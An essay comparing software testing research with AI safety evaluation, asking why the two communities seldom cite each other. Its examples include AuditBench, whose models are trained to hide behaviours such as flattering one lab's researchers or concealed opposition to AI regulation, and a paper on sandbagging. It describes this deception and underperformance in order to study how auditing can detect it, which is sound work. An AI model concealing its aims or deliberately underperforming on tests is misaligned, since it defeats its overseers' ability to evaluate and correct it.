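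Testing researchers had been examining AI systems for years by then. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) collected 144 papers on testing systems that learn from data. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021) found 115 studies on testing AI, of which 36 dealt with testing methods. Sixteen of those used metamorphic testing, six used fuzzing and five used mutation testing. This interest continued after chatbots became popular. The 2026 survey of metamorphic testing by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues included twice as many studies that tested language models as studies that used them to help with testing.

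The rush to generate tests automatically may well have taken time that testing researchers would otherwise have spent on safety. But it does not explain why safety researchers made little use of existing testing research.

### Separate conferences and different rewards

A safety researcher who followed only AI conferences would have missed most research on testing machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Testing* reports that 38% of the 144 papers it surveyed appeared at software engineering venues and only 19% at AI venues, a share it describes as surprisingly low. Another 23% had not yet been peer reviewed. These figures are from 2019, and the pattern may have changed.

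Testing researchers would have had similar trouble finding safety research. Of the 44 references in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper, 13 are to company policies, software, or posts on research blogs and websites. Someone who searched only journals and conference proceedings would find none of these.

There is less evidence about research incentives. Navaie argues that AI research favours novelty and rapid publication and gives weak incentives for reporting negative results or criticising others' work. A study of how good an existing set of tests is could easily be rewarded less than a new attack or benchmark. Wei and colleagues complain that research on testing safety has concentrated on stronger attacks and largely overlooked test quality.

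Software tools suggest a similar preference. In March 2024, Hudson and colleagues examined five popular open-source tools for testing language models. All five helped users judge responses, but none could prioritize tests or skip redundant ones, even though running large models is expensive. The sample is small, and the tools may reflect what users asked for more than what researchers were rewarded for.

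Some ideas cross between the two communities despite their separate conferences. TensorFuzz, which used coverage to search for faults in neural networks, appeared in 2019 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. One of its authors, Catherine Olsson, later helped write *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which Burden and colleagues place in both the benchmarking and "evals" traditions. ICSE, a software engineering conference, accepted the study of coverage criteria for language models by Zhou, Li and colleagues. All four papers in the reference check are also free to read online. Conferences probably separate the communities more through their reviewers, since a machine learning reviewer is unlikely to ask for a comparison with mutation testing.

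### Different words for similar things

The two fields often have different names for closely related ideas:

| Software testing | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Test oracle | Judge or grader |
| Test suite | Benchmark or "evals" |
| Mutant | Model organism |
| Metamorphic relation | Consistency check |
| Testing from an operational profile | Simulating deployment |

Inconsistent terminology makes research harder to find. Someone who searches for mutation testing of language models may find LEST, which uses that term but changes the prompts. They could easily miss AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues changed the models themselves but did not use the term.

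A shared term can also mislead because people use it for different things. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies that might buy it use them to check whether it can do a particular job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

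Different vocabulary is probably not the main obstacle, however. It should make searching difficult in both directions, yet the citations in the four reference lists go only one way. Testing researchers also learned terms such as "jailbreak" and "red-teaming" quickly enough. Some safety terms are useful in their own right. "Model organism", for example, can describe a model that researchers train to conceal its unwanted behaviour, which goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "mutant".

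### Refusals and hidden aims

Testing researchers have mostly studied one of the two senses of safety. Wei and colleagues define safety risks as the generation of harmful content, and safety testing as evaluating how well a model resists jailbreak prompts. A tester can easily see this as an ordinary testing problem, with an input, an output and a required behaviour.

Hidden aims are further from the software testing tradition, because ordinary programs rarely conceal their faults. One AuditBench model, for example, gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to prepare for more capable models that might hide such behaviour well. A safety researcher with that goal could reasonably expect little help from books on software testing.

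But the difference in subject doesn't fully explain the divide, because many safety researchers study harmful requests too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is entirely about whether judges can recognise harmful responses, which is an oracle problem, yet it cites no testing research. Fields with different subjects can also use the same method, as AuditBench's resemblance to mutation testing shows.

### Access to models and the pace of research

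Outsiders usually cannot examine the internal activity of the most advanced models. Wei and colleagues tested RACC only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and do not know whether it would work on much larger ones. Company researchers have other advantages. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, made their example training conversations with a version of the company's Claude Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful.

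However, this barrier separates company researchers from outsiders more than it separates safety researchers from testers. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper by university researchers, also left out closed models. Companies often update or withdraw these models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce, and sending harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions.

Outsiders can also do a lot without special access. Moshood and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by sending them prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, training data and investigator, so testing researchers could use them now. Reading papers about test oracles doesn't require access to a frontier model either. Outsiders can sometimes get special access too, as when OpenAI gave the ASTRAL team early access to o3-mini.

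The pace of AI research may matter more. Of the 44 references in the AuditBench paper, 28 date from 2025 or 2026, and the oldest is from 2020. Researchers who read mostly recent work will seldom come across a mutation testing paper from 1978. They also have little time to search older literature if their results may soon be out of date. *A Coin Flip for Safety* studied models that newer open models had already overtaken by the time it was published.

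The roadmap's count of papers on using language models for testing rose sixfold in a single year. Testing researchers can therefore move quickly when a subject interests them, so speed alone does not explain why they have largely stayed out of language model safety.

### Methods from other fields

The two communities may have stayed separate because safety researchers could find methods elsewhere. According to Burden and colleagues, benchmarking goes back to a system of shared tasks that AI researchers developed in the 1980s, and "evals" grew largely out of concern about the risks of language models. Researchers from machine learning and security brought their own methods for comparing and attacking systems. They could use established statistics to correct a judge's errors or decide how many runs to make.

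The study of judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is a good example. The researchers wanted to know whether agreement between judges is a sign that their verdict is correct. They measured agreement with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

agreement = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call a response harmful. If four judges all agree, the score is 1. If they split two against two, p is 0.5 and the score is 0. A split of three against one gives 0.19, much closer to the score for an even split than to the score for full agreement. High scores did not reliably indicate correct verdicts, because the judges made some of the same mistakes.

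Knight and Leveson's experiment would have given the researchers reason to expect this result, but they could not have learned from it how often today's judges fail on the same inputs. To find that out, they needed new data and a way to measure agreement, and they already had both.

The reference lists fit this explanation better than the other five. Testing researchers who wanted to study harmful requests had to use safety research because it was the source of the prompts and attacks, while safety researchers could do most of what they wanted without testing research. This evidence is indirect because a reference list shows what researchers cited, not what they read or considered and rejected. Interviews with safety researchers would test the explanation better.

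The explanation is also weaker for some problems, such as recognizing when a test set leaves out an important kind of attack. Statistics can show how uncertain a failure rate is for a given set of requests, but it cannot detect such omissions. Testing researchers have worked on this problem for decades, with mixed success, and safety researchers had fewer alternatives to that work.

### People who worked on both sides

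Francis Rhys Ward described the divide from personal experience in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He had worked at York on a programme on showing that autonomous systems are safe, then moved to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values. He found two groups that both called their work AI safety. Safety engineers set requirements for current systems, such as autonomous vehicles, and gathered evidence that the systems met them. The other group worried mainly about future AI that might be more intelligent than people, and about how to give it the right goals.

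Ward thought engineers could learn from AI safety researchers about the problems that more powerful AI might bring, and safety researchers could use engineering methods to deal with those problems. He also mentioned a talk by Aryeh Englander at Johns Hopkins that called for more awareness and collaboration between the two groups.

His account supports the idea that different goals and different uses of the same words kept researchers apart. But it concerns safety engineering rather than software testing. Safety engineering studies how whole systems can cause harm, and tests are only one source of evidence. The account also predates ChatGPT, and AI safety researchers now spend much more time on systems already in use.

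Ward later helped write a paper on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite that paper, so someone with a background in safety engineering contributed to the research behind AuditBench, although counting references to software testing would not show this. People also move in the other direction. Zeming Wei, the RACC paper's first author, had published research on jailbreaks in 2023. Nobody knows how common such careers are, but they suggest that the two communities are not completely closed.

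### Whether the separation was reasonable

Safety researchers could defend the separation by pointing out that many assumptions of classical testing fail for language models. Formal verification is an extreme case, which Burden and colleagues consider hard to apply to general-purpose AI because researchers do not understand the systems well enough. Safety researchers could also cite the poor record of neuron coverage as a guide to faults.

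Navaie makes the more general objection that no finite set of tests could prove a general-purpose model safe. This is a weak reason to ignore testing research, because it applies equally to benchmarks and red-teaming, and testing researchers have accepted a similar limit since Dijkstra's time.

The best counterargument is that some methods for measuring the quality of tests do not need the classical assumptions. Mutation testing, which plants faults to see whether tests find them, can work without readable code, a complete specification or identical outputs on every run. It also avoids much of the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct, because the researcher already knows what the tests should find. AuditBench demonstrates this with language models, repeating its audits to allow for random variation.

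This reply does not cover every measure of test quality. Code coverage depends on the structure of the program, and a mutation score is useful only if the planted faults resemble real ones. AuditBench also shows that safety researchers could find the main idea on their own. The older literature could still have helped them with details, such as how to count false alarms and how to handle planted faults that never appear.

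Machine learning already had some of the advice that software testing research could have offered. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 models to develop the auditing tools and then included those models in their results. In one of their main examples, which used one of those 12 models, a tool that reads the model's internal activity raised detection of its hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A mutation tester would want a separate score for faults that nobody had used to design the tests, and a machine learning researcher would likewise want a separate score on held-out data.
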